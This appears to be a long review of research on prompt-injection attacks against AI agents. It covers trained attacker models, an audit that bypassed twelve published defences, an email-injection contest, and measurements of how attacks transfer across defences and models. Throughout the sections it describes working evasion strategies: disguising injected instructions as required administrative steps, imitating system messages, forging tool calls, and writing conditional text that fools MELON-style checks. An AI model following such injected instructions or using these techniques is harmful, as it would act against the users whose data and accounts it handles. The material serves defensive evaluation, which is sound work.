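The attacker's success depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate targets. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano left the attacker nearly ineffective against Luna, and leaving out Luna reduced ASR@10 on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. The overall rates include the GitHub tasks used in training. On the other two task sets, shopping and daily life, ASR@10 was about 93% for Luna and 39% for Terra, so the attacker had not merely memorised its training cases.

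A quick test before each stage can predict whether training will work. Before training on the next target, Yin and colleagues froze the attacker and tried it ten times on each of the 180 GitHub cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After the Luna stage, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, spread over 11 of the 180 cases (6.1%). That rate was too low for a useful attack but high enough to produce some mixed groups, and further training then raised it. Zero successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't prove that success was impossible, since a true rate of 0.1% would produce that result about one time in six.

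The budget did not cover a training stage against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. In the same check, the attacker trained against Terra succeeded on 16.7% of the GitHub cases against Sol within ten attempts, so it would probably have some successes to learn from in a further stage.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues used a similar idea when they carried a GCG string through successive checkpoints of a hardened model. OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, trains alongside the models it attacks, so they also get gradually stronger.

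A 0% success rate for a trained attacker can mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker never began to learn. PISmith scored 0% on Luna, but the same algorithm broke most cases when it started from better weights. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which RL-Hammer got an undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent to transfer money, but still failed against a fine-tuned version after 20 epochs of training. One failed run is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a developer who reports a 0% rate should also report whether the attacker received any rewards during training.

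Yin and colleagues use a single GitHub case to illustrate what the attacker learned at each stage. The version trained on GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to abandon the user's task. The version trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the attacker's action as a required first step, though it still used threats and pressure. After the Luna and Terra stages, the pressure had mostly gone and the text read like a revised task description. The prompt hadn't suggested this approach, and Hofer and colleagues had seen similar injections work on GPT-5. One case is only an illustration, but it offers a plausible reason why GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target: training on it reinforced direct orders to abandon the task, which stronger models resist.

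The trained attackers also worked, with varying success, on AgentDojo and on models not used in their training, including one hardened with the SecOPD defence.

### What ten attempts add

On Terra, the average attempt succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every case had that same chance and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.183)¹⁰ ≈ 87%

of cases. The observed ASR@10 was 45.0%. The successes were therefore concentrated in some of the cases. All of them fell within that 45%, where an average of about four attempts in ten worked (18.3 / 45.0 = 0.41). In the other 55%, all ten attempts failed.

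The type of task explains some of this. ASR@10 was 58.3% on the GitHub tasks, 45.0% on daily life and 31.7% on shopping. But cases must also differ a great deal within each set. ASR@1 on the GitHub tasks was 29.2%, which would give an ASR@10 of about 97% if every case were equally vulnerable. More reasoning by the target made little difference. ASR@10 fell from 48.4% at Terra's low reasoning setting to 43.6% at its high setting.

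The cases where all ten injections failed are not necessarily safe, since ten attempts can easily miss a small chance of success. The injections also came from the same attacker model, which may use much the same approach each time, and an attacker with another approach might succeed on different cases.

Because of this concentration, the risk from repeated attacks depends on how they are spread across users. On these figures, ten emails to one randomly chosen user would succeed at least once 45% of the time, while one email to each of ten users with unrelated tasks would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

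## An audit of twelve published defences

Most of the studies discussed so far introduce one attack and try it on a few targets. Nasr and colleagues instead took twelve published defences and looked for an attack that would break each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues bypassed all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, first released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

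### One loop, four kinds of attacker

In every attack in the study, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. This loop takes four forms. The first is gradient search with GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used on only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning form, an attacker model writes a text, sees the system's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds, with only the best score counting. After 32 such sessions on a case, GRPO updates the attacker model's weights. The attacker model had no safety training, which should avoid the refusals that limited some TAP searches, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Most of the scores used the probability of the target output, so this form needs access to those probabilities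 as well as the system's written answers.

The third form is a genetic search in which a language model writes the mutations. A database keeps past attempts in separate groups and files the best ones by length and diversity, so that one style of attack doesn't crowd out the others. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts, with the agent's responses and a critic model's ratings from 1 to 10, and writes eight new candidates. The search stops after 800 queries to the agent. In the fourth form, people go through the same steps by hand.

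Automatic scores can mislead. In the test of StruQ, the attacker model could choose the word that the target had to produce. It learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The score was high but provided little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise researchers to read the successful attacks as well as count them.

### Results on AgentDojo

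Eight of the defences protect agents that call tools. Seven are additions to a model, and the eighth is the hardened model Meta-SecAlign-70B, which has its own column. Nasr and colleagues tested all eight with the genetic search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and office suites. A case counts as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeded.

| Added defence | Static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini | Search on Meta-SecAlign-70B | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
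|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 84% | 58% |

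The static template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. A developer who tested only with that template would have judged every configuration of the model equally secure, even though the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

### Prompting and training

Spotlighting and sandwiching change only the model's input, so the same model still decides what to do. The texts that got past them typically presented the attacker's email as a log entry or confirmation that had to be sent before the assistant could answer the user's question. Sandwiching repeats the question after the tool result, which does not contradict that claim.

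The prompting defences added no robustness on three of the four models Nasr and colleagues tested, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting reduced broken cases from 60 to about 38 out of 80, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. They conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness and don't discuss this exception. The third prompting defence, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization), adds an optimised protective text to the prompt to stop jailbreaks. They bypassed it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using gradients and reinforcement learning.

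Meta-SecAlign had the largest drop in robustness among the trained defences. The attack success rate against it on AgentDojo rose from a reported 2% with the static attack to 96% with the search. Reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, usually by imitating a system-level instruction. It also reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content.

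Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure to developers training these models on a fixed set of attacks, which did not generalise to attacks found later. The same problem is familiar from computer vision. The training did slow the search, with the median successful search taking 37 queries on Meta-SecAlign-70B, compared with 14 on Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is built on. The extra queries are a small obstacle for an attacker who can automate them.

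### Detectors and context

Three of the four detectors are small fine-tuned classifiers. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The search received each detector's confidence score and verdict along with the agent's response, so it could learn which wordings the detectors tended to flag.

One text that got past the Protect AI detector was a short note falsely claiming that company policy required deleting a temporary tracking file whenever someone moved a meeting. A detector given only the note cannot determine that the claim is false or that the file matters to the user. Flagging every instruction of this kind would block a great deal of genuine mail, because offices send similar notes all the time.

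PIGuard, the most resistant detector, seems to trade utility for resistance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it limited the search attack to a 71% success rate, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They also write that all the detectors substantially reduce utility, although PromptGuard lowered Gemini's task completion by only two percentage points and stopped very few attacks.

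The figures for the Protect AI detector cover fewer cases than the other figures do. The detector sometimes flagged the secret the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it, so Nasr and colleagues left out the goals this made impossible. Excluding them may explain why GPT-5 Mini looks more vulnerable with this detector (81%) than without it (75%).

The Meta-SecAlign column also gives some evidence about layered defences, since each defence in it is added to a hardened model. PIGuard let through 64% of attacks with Meta-SecAlign and 61% with the ordinary Llama model. Hardening the model prevented no additional attacks in that pair, though the median number of queries in a successful search rose from 45 to 93.

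### Hidden test signals

Two of the defences depend on a secret the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, and the system flags the text as an injection. Its developers had reported that it detected almost all attacks, including GCG strings.

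The test of Data Sentinel used two text-classification tasks instead of an agent. The attacker had to make a model assigned to classify sentiment detect spam instead, or the reverse, without triggering the detector. Reinforcement learning achieved over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, about the same as with no defence. Early in training, the attacker's simple orders all failed. The attacker then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. The final text kept the appearance of the original task but redefined its terms, for instance by treating sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam. This gave the detector model no obvious order to follow, so it kept repeating its key.

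MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke 76% of cases without knowing about the second run, because some texts happened to work only when the user's real request was present. The defence therefore had little value even while it was secret. When Nasr and colleagues described MELON to the attacker, it soon wrote conditional instructions that asked for the malicious action during the user's task and for something harmless during a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

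### People and the automatic search

Nasr and colleagues gathered the human attacks through a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Competitors wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and revised the text. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter texts scored higher, which encouraged people who had already won to keep looking for new approaches.

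The competition and the automatic search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded in each scenario. The search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 (69%), so automatic attacks alone would have missed nine weaknesses that people found.

This compares a crowd with a single search. Hundreds of people might attempt a scenario, each starting afresh, whereas the search ran only once. Nasr and colleagues say that its results vary a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two. So the search performed about as well as a skilled individual, and several independent runs might have narrowed the gap with the crowd.

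The success rates per submission are much less informative. On one Slack task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A detector that only blocks text is unlikely to make an agent easier to fool, so the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted shortened versions of a winning text. Nasr and colleagues also write that competitors beat every challenge in the study, yet they list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 on a travel task, with and without the Protect AI detector. Either fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded there, or the claim applies to a smaller set of challenges.

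### How large a budget is fair

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should give the attacker considerable resources, because no experiment can prove that a defence is secure. The best evidence an experiment can provide is that a determined attack failed. A failed attack with a small budget is weak evidence, since the next attacker may try for longer.

A real attacker might not get 800 attempts on Maria's inbox, with a full view of her assistant's response after each, but the successful searches usually needed far fewer. Depending on the model and defence, the median was between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians leave out the searches that failed, so they understate the effort for a typical case. The cost is also modest. Nasr and colleagues did not release their code, but *SecPO* includes a reimplementation with cheaper models that costs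 less than $200 for all 80 cases, or less than $2.50 a case, even if every search uses its full budget.

The objection is stronger when applied to feedback. A stranger who emails Maria doesn't see her assistant's tool calls or a detector's confidence score. The stranger could practise on a private copy of the system, but Maria's real one may have a different model, prompt or filters, and the audit did not test whether an attack developed on a copy still works on the real system.

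Budgets also explain some apparent contradictions between studies. Yin and colleagues found that three search methods succeeded 11% to 21% of the time on average against the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B, far below the 96% in the audit. They measured single attempts on text tasks, while the audit counts a case as broken if any of 800 queries works.

More recent models show the same dependence on budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 cooperating AI agents searched for injections in 100 new scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its external defences switched off, held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries, but in only 66% after the full 320. The results also depended on the attacker model. The 87% was measured with another copy of Argon as the attacker. When weaker Gemini Flash models wrote the injections, Argon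 held out in every scenario for 150 queries, so a developer testing with only those models would have missed the failures. These rates are not comparable with those on AgentDojo, because the attacker's goals were random harmless tool calls, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft.

### Twelve separate attacks

The audit is strong evidence that each of the twelve defences can fail, but much weaker evidence about how they compare, because the tests differed. Four defences were not tested on AgentDojo. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested with harmful requests from users, StruQ on whether it could keep the model from producing a chosen word, and Data Sentinel on whether it could protect a text classifier. A 100% rate in one of these tests and a 71% rate in another therefore don't show which defence is stronger.

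Even on AgentDojo, the ranking of defences depends on the model. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but spotlighting had the lowest with GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting also left far more of the agent's ordinary abilities intact. Changing the model often made a larger difference than changing the defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search better than Gemini did with any added defence except PIGuard.

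The study ran a new search for each case and each defence, and it did not find one string that defeats every defence. Nasr and colleagues report no test of a string from one defence on another, so their results fill only the diagonal of the transfer matrix. Their published examples suggest that some transfer is likely. For one task about the participants in a calendar event, nearly all the successful texts against different defences present the attacker's email as an administrative step that must come before the list of participants. But the researchers picked those examples, and a shared theme doesn't guarantee that the exact wording would work against another defence.

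The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL, because an injection is bound to fail against them in most of the 80 cases. They add that such systems suit a limited range of tasks and reduce utility. The audit therefore covers defences that rely on a model or classifier to resist injections, and provides little evidence about those that restrict what the agent can do.

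### Replies and later tests

The revised version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) accepts the audit's result and says that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". The paper's own gradient tests, which used GCG on a text benchmark, had already found success rates of 21% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 47% for the 70-billion-parameter one, much higher than the 2% from the static attack.

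Two of them wrote *SecPO* with new colleagues and the member of the audit team who had built the genetic search. They reran that search, and one of its authors confirmed that the reproduction was faithful. On the newer model Qwen3.6-27B, with sandwiching switched on, the search broke 81.3% of the 80 cases before hardening and 78.8% after hardening with the Meta-SecAlign method, a difference of two cases. Their new training method lowered the rate to 8.8%. They use this result to dispute the idea that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure", but they don't dispute the audit's finding about the older method.

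Data Sentinel also failed against different attacks in two other studies. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), which appeared a few months before the audit, describes an injection that gets the detector model to find the secret key in its own instructions and return it. The attack needs no prior knowledge of the key and worked 94% of the time on average. The detector caught fewer than 13% of injections for every task except summarisation, which its developers had used in training and where it still caught 53.5%. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used GCG to find a universal 20-token suffix, which raised the evasion rate from zero to 100% for injections that asked for spam detection. To succeed, an attacker would still need the main model to obey the injection.

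*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a gap between static and adaptive tests. On two target models, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defence the paper covered.

Newer products resist better when the attacker has few queries. Kurakin and colleagues re-tested the same 80 AgentDojo cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Their own attack broke six cases within 25 queries, and an openly available attack broke two. In the original audit, the search broke every case on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with a median of 13 queries, so at least 40 of the 80 took 13 queries or fewer. The comparison mixes changes in the model, the defences and the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues say such re-tests are hard to do properly because most researchers withhold their attack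 code and attacker models for fear of misuse.

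## Measurements of transfer across defences

The audit by Nasr and colleagues does not show what happens when an attacker optimises a text against one defence and then uses it against another. Evidence comes from gradient-optimised strings tested on several defences in turn, emails that people wrote for a public contest, and a trained attacker tested on a hardened model it had never encountered.

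### Gradient strings tried on every defence

Zhan and colleagues tuned a set of strings on each of their eight defences, then tested every set against every defence. They also tested plain injections and strings tuned on the undefended agent as baselines. With both agents, the strings tuned on a defence were usually the most effective against it.

The matched strings did much better than any others against five defences: the fine-tuned detector, sandwiching, fine-tuning on failed attacks, paraphrasing and the perplexity filter. The first three had stopped the largest number of plain injections on the Vicuna agent. Zhan and colleagues report no such lead for the warning, the delimiters or the prompted detector. This is unsurprising, because a warning or a pair of delimiters adds little to the prompt, so tuning a string on the undefended agent is close to tuning it on the defended one. The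 prompted detector missed about two-thirds of plain injections on Vicuna, so a string could often get past it without being tuned against it.

The perplexity filter lets all plain injections through, so their success rates should stay at 56% on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. With the filter in place, strings tuned on the undefended agents succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. Compared with sending the bare instruction, adding a tuned string therefore lowered the success rate by 32 percentage points on Vicuna and raised it by 13 on Llama. The filter flagged 65% of the tuned strings. If that rate applies to both agents, about two-thirds of the strings that got through still worked. The tuned strings failed mainly because the filter caught them.

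Selection can't explain these results, because the rates cover all 100 cases, including those where the search failed. Llama gives the clearer test of transfer, because attacks with a transferred string could often succeed on Vicuna even if the string had no effect.

The strings in each row of the grid differ in the search method used as well as in the defence they were optimised against. Those for the perplexity filter are fluent text, while those for most of the other defences are short gibberish. A set of strings may therefore transfer poorly because of the method that produced it. The grid is still good evidence that these defences don't all share one weakness that a short token string can exploit, but it is a poor guide to attacks in ordinary prose.

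### Emails written for a contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that collected prose attacks in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants sent 461,640 emails, 208,095 of them distinct, to a simulated mail assistant much like Maria's. An email succeeded if the assistant retrieved it, no detector flagged it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. Participants knew in general how each defence worked and learned which of these stages an email had passed, but never saw what the assistant wrote. Their emails were adaptive attacks worded by people rather than by an automatic search.

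The first phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of four reading tasks, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini) and five defence settings. In one task, the assistant summarised the two latest emails. In another, it summarised ten emails, with the attacker's in the middle. In the other two, the user asked about a topic, and the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. The fourth task also required the attacker to steal a profit forecast from a different email.

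The defence settings were:

- spotlighting, with both delimiters and datamarking;
- Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products;
- a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection;
- TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails and looks for signs that its task has changed;
- all four at once.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded. Evading the detectors seems to have conflicted with controlling the assistant, since about 19% of flagged emails triggered the send-mail tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. The unflagged emails presumably include all those sent to the spotlighting levels, which had no detector, so spotlighting itself may explain part of the gap.

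### The same attacks in front of four detectors

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each detector on the same 25,323 first-phase attacks, regardless of which defence each attack had originally faced. All of these attacks had made the assistant call the send-mail tool, and the set included those that a detector had caught. The judge missed 0.6% of the attacks and the text classifier missed 39.6%. TaskTracker missed 23.9% when it read the activations of Phi-3 and 11.9% with the newer Phi-4.

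They also report how many attacks got past various combinations. If the detectors' misses were independent, multiplying the individual rates would predict these figures.

| Combination | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
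| Classifier and judge | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% |

TaskTracker with Phi-3 missed 28% of the attacks that evaded the classifier, only slightly more than the 24% it missed overall. The two versions of TaskTracker missed the same attacks much more often than chance would predict. The Phi-4 version missed about 31% of the attacks that the Phi-3 version missed, compared with 12% of all attacks. This is fairly direct evidence that detectors using the same method share a weakness, and that detectors using different methods share a much smaller one.

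About 50 attacks evaded all four detectors, compared with the two expected if the detectors failed independently. Many of the contest emails read like ordinary office mail, and some of these may contain little that any detector could flag. One successful email was written as a friendly note from a colleague asking for a forgotten confirmation.

These overlaps can't come from an agent's general tendency to follow injections, because every attack in the set had already triggered the tool and the replay tested only the detectors. Near copies are a more serious concern, since participants often revised one text many times and a single evasive template could account for many of the joint misses. The set also mixes emails written to evade a particular detector with emails written for levels that didn't use it.

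Attacks written against the second phase's updated classifier also evaded the older version more often. The old version detected 42.5% of 3,688 replayed second-phase attacks, down from 60.4% of first-phase attacks. The updated version's rate fell slightly further, from 67.8% to 48.7%. Rewording an email to evade one version apparently helped against the other. TaskTracker's detection rate rose instead, with the Phi-4 version detecting 99.8% of second-phase attacks, up from 88.1%. The organisers had also added prompt instructions, stricter input cleaning and a blocklist of paraphrased first-phase attacks, so the change in wording can't be attributed to the new classifier alone.

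### Two models behind one defence

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used the contest records to estimate how often an email that succeeded on one model also succeeded on the other. The estimate covers cases in which the same team sent an identical email to both models with the same defence in place. Successful emails transferred in 44 of 307 comparisons (14.3%). The rate was 4 of 88 with spotlighting and 14 of 36 with the judge.

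Each of these comparisons changes the model and keeps the defence the same, so the figures measure transfer between models. An attacker can't use them to predict whether an email written for spotlighting will also get past a judge.

These rates also rest on few emails. An email that worked on both models is counted twice, once in each direction, so only 22 of 285 distinct pairs (7.7%) worked on both. With the same correction, the spotlighting rate comes from two of 86 emails and the judge rate from seven of 29. The gap between those two rates would rarely arise by chance if the emails were independent, but emails from the same team often resemble one another.

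A plausible reason for the gap is that the judge sits outside the assistant, so an email that gets past it with one model will probably get past it with the other. Spotlighting changes what each model reads, and it affected the two models very differently. On the tasks with longer contexts, almost no submission succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the formatting properly. A low transfer rate under spotlighting may partly reflect this problem.

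Selection bias is a larger problem here than in the gradient studies. Teams chose which emails to resubmit, and may have picked an email because it looked general or because they had run out of other ideas. A random sample of successful emails could transfer at a higher or lower rate, so the measured rates don't show whether the defences share a weakness.

### Old attacks against a new defence

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, modifies a model's internal activations. For each model, Russinovich finds a direction associated with obeying injected instructions. While the model reads a tool result, CounterSteer subtracts that direction from the activation of every token. It does not alter the text and has no detector to evade.

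Russinovich tested CounterSteer in 2,052 runs, replaying 2,018 distinct emails that had fully succeeded in the contest. Of these emails, 22 had beaten all the contest's defences at once. On the open model gpt-oss-20b, 128 runs succeeded without CounterSteer and none with it.

Unlike the resubmission figures, this design includes a control, because the model is the same in both conditions. But 94% of the replays failed against the undefended model, so the evidence for CounterSteer comes from the other 128. If those were a random sample of working attacks, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. The bound doesn't cover emails written to get past CounterSteer, because people wrote the replayed emails for other defences and other models.

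The replay results also suggest that faked conversation structure transfers better than encoding or obfuscation. Texts that faked this structure, for example with a false change of speaker or a forged tool call, succeeded in roughly 10% to 30% of undefended runs, depending on the type and the model. They made up at least 90% of the successes on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Texts that relied on encoding or obfuscation, which participants used mainly to evade detectors, succeeded about 0.4% of the time when those detectors were absent.

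Russinovich also ran gradient searches. Strings tuned on the undefended gpt-oss-20b worked on that model in five of eight cases, and in none of the eight with CounterSteer switched on. With so few cases, the true success rate against CounterSteer could still be as high as about 32%. In a second test, the attacker rebuilt the defence from its published recipe and tuned strings on the copy. None of 12 worked on the real defence, but none had worked on the copy either, so there was no successful attack to transfer.

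Finally, Russinovich gave the search the exact direction and strength that CounterSteer uses. The search succeeded against the defence in two of 52 cases. Without the defence, the same strings worked in 22 of the 52 cases, compared with 26 for the plain injection, so the search had added little of general use to an attacker. One of the two successful strings worked only with the defence switched on, a small example of a string tuned so closely to a defence that it fails on the bare model.

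Because the matched attack did so poorly, these experiments can't show whether the defence resists transfer or the gradient search works badly on this model.

### One set of phrasings, five conditions

Some injections change only the arguments an agent passes to a tool, not which tool it calls. For example, an assistant asked to pay a bill makes the payment, but to an account number taken from a stranger's email. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation and tested 24 fixed phrasings of it in each of 18 cases, using gpt-oss-20b with and without defences.

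One defence, CachePrune, removes parts of the model's stored representation of untrusted text. Another is a version of gpt-oss-20b that Russinovich trained with the SecAlign method.

| Condition | Attempts that succeeded | Cases where any phrasing succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.8% | 18 of 18 |
| CachePrune | 60.4% | 17 of 18 |
| Spotlighting | 59.5% | 18 of 18 |
| CounterSteer | 30.3% | 13 of 18 |
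| SecAlign training | 0.2% | 1 of 18 |

The undefended rate in the first row suggests that CachePrune and spotlighting do little against this kind of attack, and that the phrasings exploit the underlying model rather than a weakness the two defences share. CounterSteer cuts the success rate by more than half, but an attacker who can try all 24 phrasings still succeeds in most cases.

The SecAlign result calls for more caution because the training data covered the same families of phrasing as the attacks. It shows that training can fix a known weakness, but new phrasings might still work. All the results in the table also depend on a generous definition of success, which includes any case where the injected text altered the targeted argument. When Russinovich required the attacker's exact content, no condition had more than four successes in 18 cases.

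### A trained attacker and an unseen hardened model

Yin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B hardened with SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive injections. They used the attacker that had been trained against successive targets up to GPT-5.6-Terra, which had never trained against SecOPD.

| Attack on AgentDyn | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Static template | 3.6% | not reported |
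| Attacker model before training | 0% | 0% |
| Trained attacker, all tasks | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| Trained attacker, GitHub tasks | 41.4% | 80.0% |
| Trained attacker, daily-life tasks | 67.4% | 97.5% |
| Trained attacker, shopping tasks | 36.1% | 82.8% |

The first two rows rule out the explanation that the hardened model obeys whatever it reads. Memorised training cases can't explain the result either, because the attacker had trained only on the GitHub tasks and did better on the daily life tasks. Yin and colleagues also didn't restrict the test to cases that had worked on Terra.

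Their main results don't include Qwen3.6-27B without SecOPD, so the defence's contribution is unknown. With an ASR@1 of 49.0%, SecOPD could have halved a very high rate or made no difference to this attacker. The 81.3% success rate that the *SecPO* experiments found before hardening can't be used as the baseline, because the attack, benchmark and counting method all differ. Measuring the baseline would require no more training, only the same 5,600 attempts (ten on each of 560 cases) against the unhardened model.

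The result also concerns transfer of the attacker rather than of individual strings. The attacker wrote new injections for every case, so its learned way of writing them carried over. The result doesn't show whether any single text works on both Terra and the SecOPD model. A shared weakness is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment can't show whether it lies in the defences or in the models.

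When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attack emails from the contest on Meta-SecAlign-70B, 32% succeeded, although its developers had measured rates below 5% on older benchmarks. Human-written attacks were therefore a much harder test than static templates. This replay also left out the undefended base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so it can't show how many of these attacks the hardening stopped.

### Stacked defences

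Combining defences should help most when their weaknesses don't overlap. The contest lets us test this with attackers who knew about the combination. For the profit-forecast task on GPT-4o-mini, Abdelnabi and colleagues calculated what share of the teams that attacked each defence eventually beat it.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
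| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% |
| All four | 16.6% |

The full stack stopped about half of the teams that could be expected to beat the judge alone. If success on each defence were independent, only 4.4% of teams would have beaten all four. Skilled teams probably did well against every defence, and those that attempted the stack may have been better than average. Teams could also write a new email for the stack, so the table shows how well people adapt rather than how well a fixed text transfers.

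In the second phase, no submission beat the full stack of improved defences on GPT-4o-mini. Participants had five weeks, but this phase used only the two summarising tasks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which of the many changes was responsible for the result. Stacking detectors also increases false alarms. The organisers had set each of the three detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts, so together they could flag almost 15% if no two flagged the same harmless text.

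A much smaller experiment tested inputs tuned to one detector against a full stack of detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source tool that includes a detector for abrupt changes in writing style. That detector ignores very short texts, so an attacker could reduce its detection rate from 100% to zero by keeping the injection brief. The full stack still caught all 20 of the shortened attacks, and caught 14 with its trained semantic classifier switched off.

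Shortening the attacks exploited a particular weakness of the style detector, and there was little reason to expect it to fool a classifier based on meaning. The attacker did not try to evade the other detectors. Without the semantic classifier, the stack caught 14 of the 20 shortened attacks (70%), close to the 73% it caught on a separate set of 30 business documents with paraphrased injections. The shortened attacks may therefore have been about as hard as usual for the remaining detectors. In another of Munirathinam's tests, an attacker who knew how a word-matching detector scored synonyms reduced its detections from 19 of 20 to none. A similarly informed attack on the whole stack would be a more useful test.

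Layers can also duplicate one another. The contest's own prompts contained two warnings, one in the system message and one beside the user's request, and Russinovich's replay on the undefended gpt-oss-20b kept both. Removing both raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4% in a sample of 256 runs. With either one left in place, the rate stayed close to 7.0%. A developer who removed the warnings one at a time would have concluded that neither had any effect.

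## Measurements of transfer across models and tasks

An attacker who can't test anything on Maria's assistant has to prepare the attack on another model, and usually has to guess what request the assistant will be handling. The attacker can prepare a finished string and send it unchanged, or train an attacker model that writes a new text for each case. Strings found by gradient search have transferred mainly to models closely related to the one they were optimised on. Attacker models have transferred to models from other companies, though with very uneven success.

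### Gradient strings on other models

Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tested them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 AgentDojo task pairs and no added defences.

| Model under attack | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
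| Qwen3-235B, Thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings became less effective as the models grew, and slightly less effective when the model reasoned at length before answering. Outside the family they almost stopped working. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, so they split a string in the same way, while another company's model usually splits it differently. Hofer and colleagues point to differences in architecture and training, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

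Testing only strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B makes the failures on GPT-5 and Claude more convincing, because every string had worked on at least one model. This selection also raised the success rate on Qwen3-4B more for single-task strings than for universal ones, so some of the steeper fall in the single-task column may be due to chance successes on Qwen3-4B that didn't repeat on other models.

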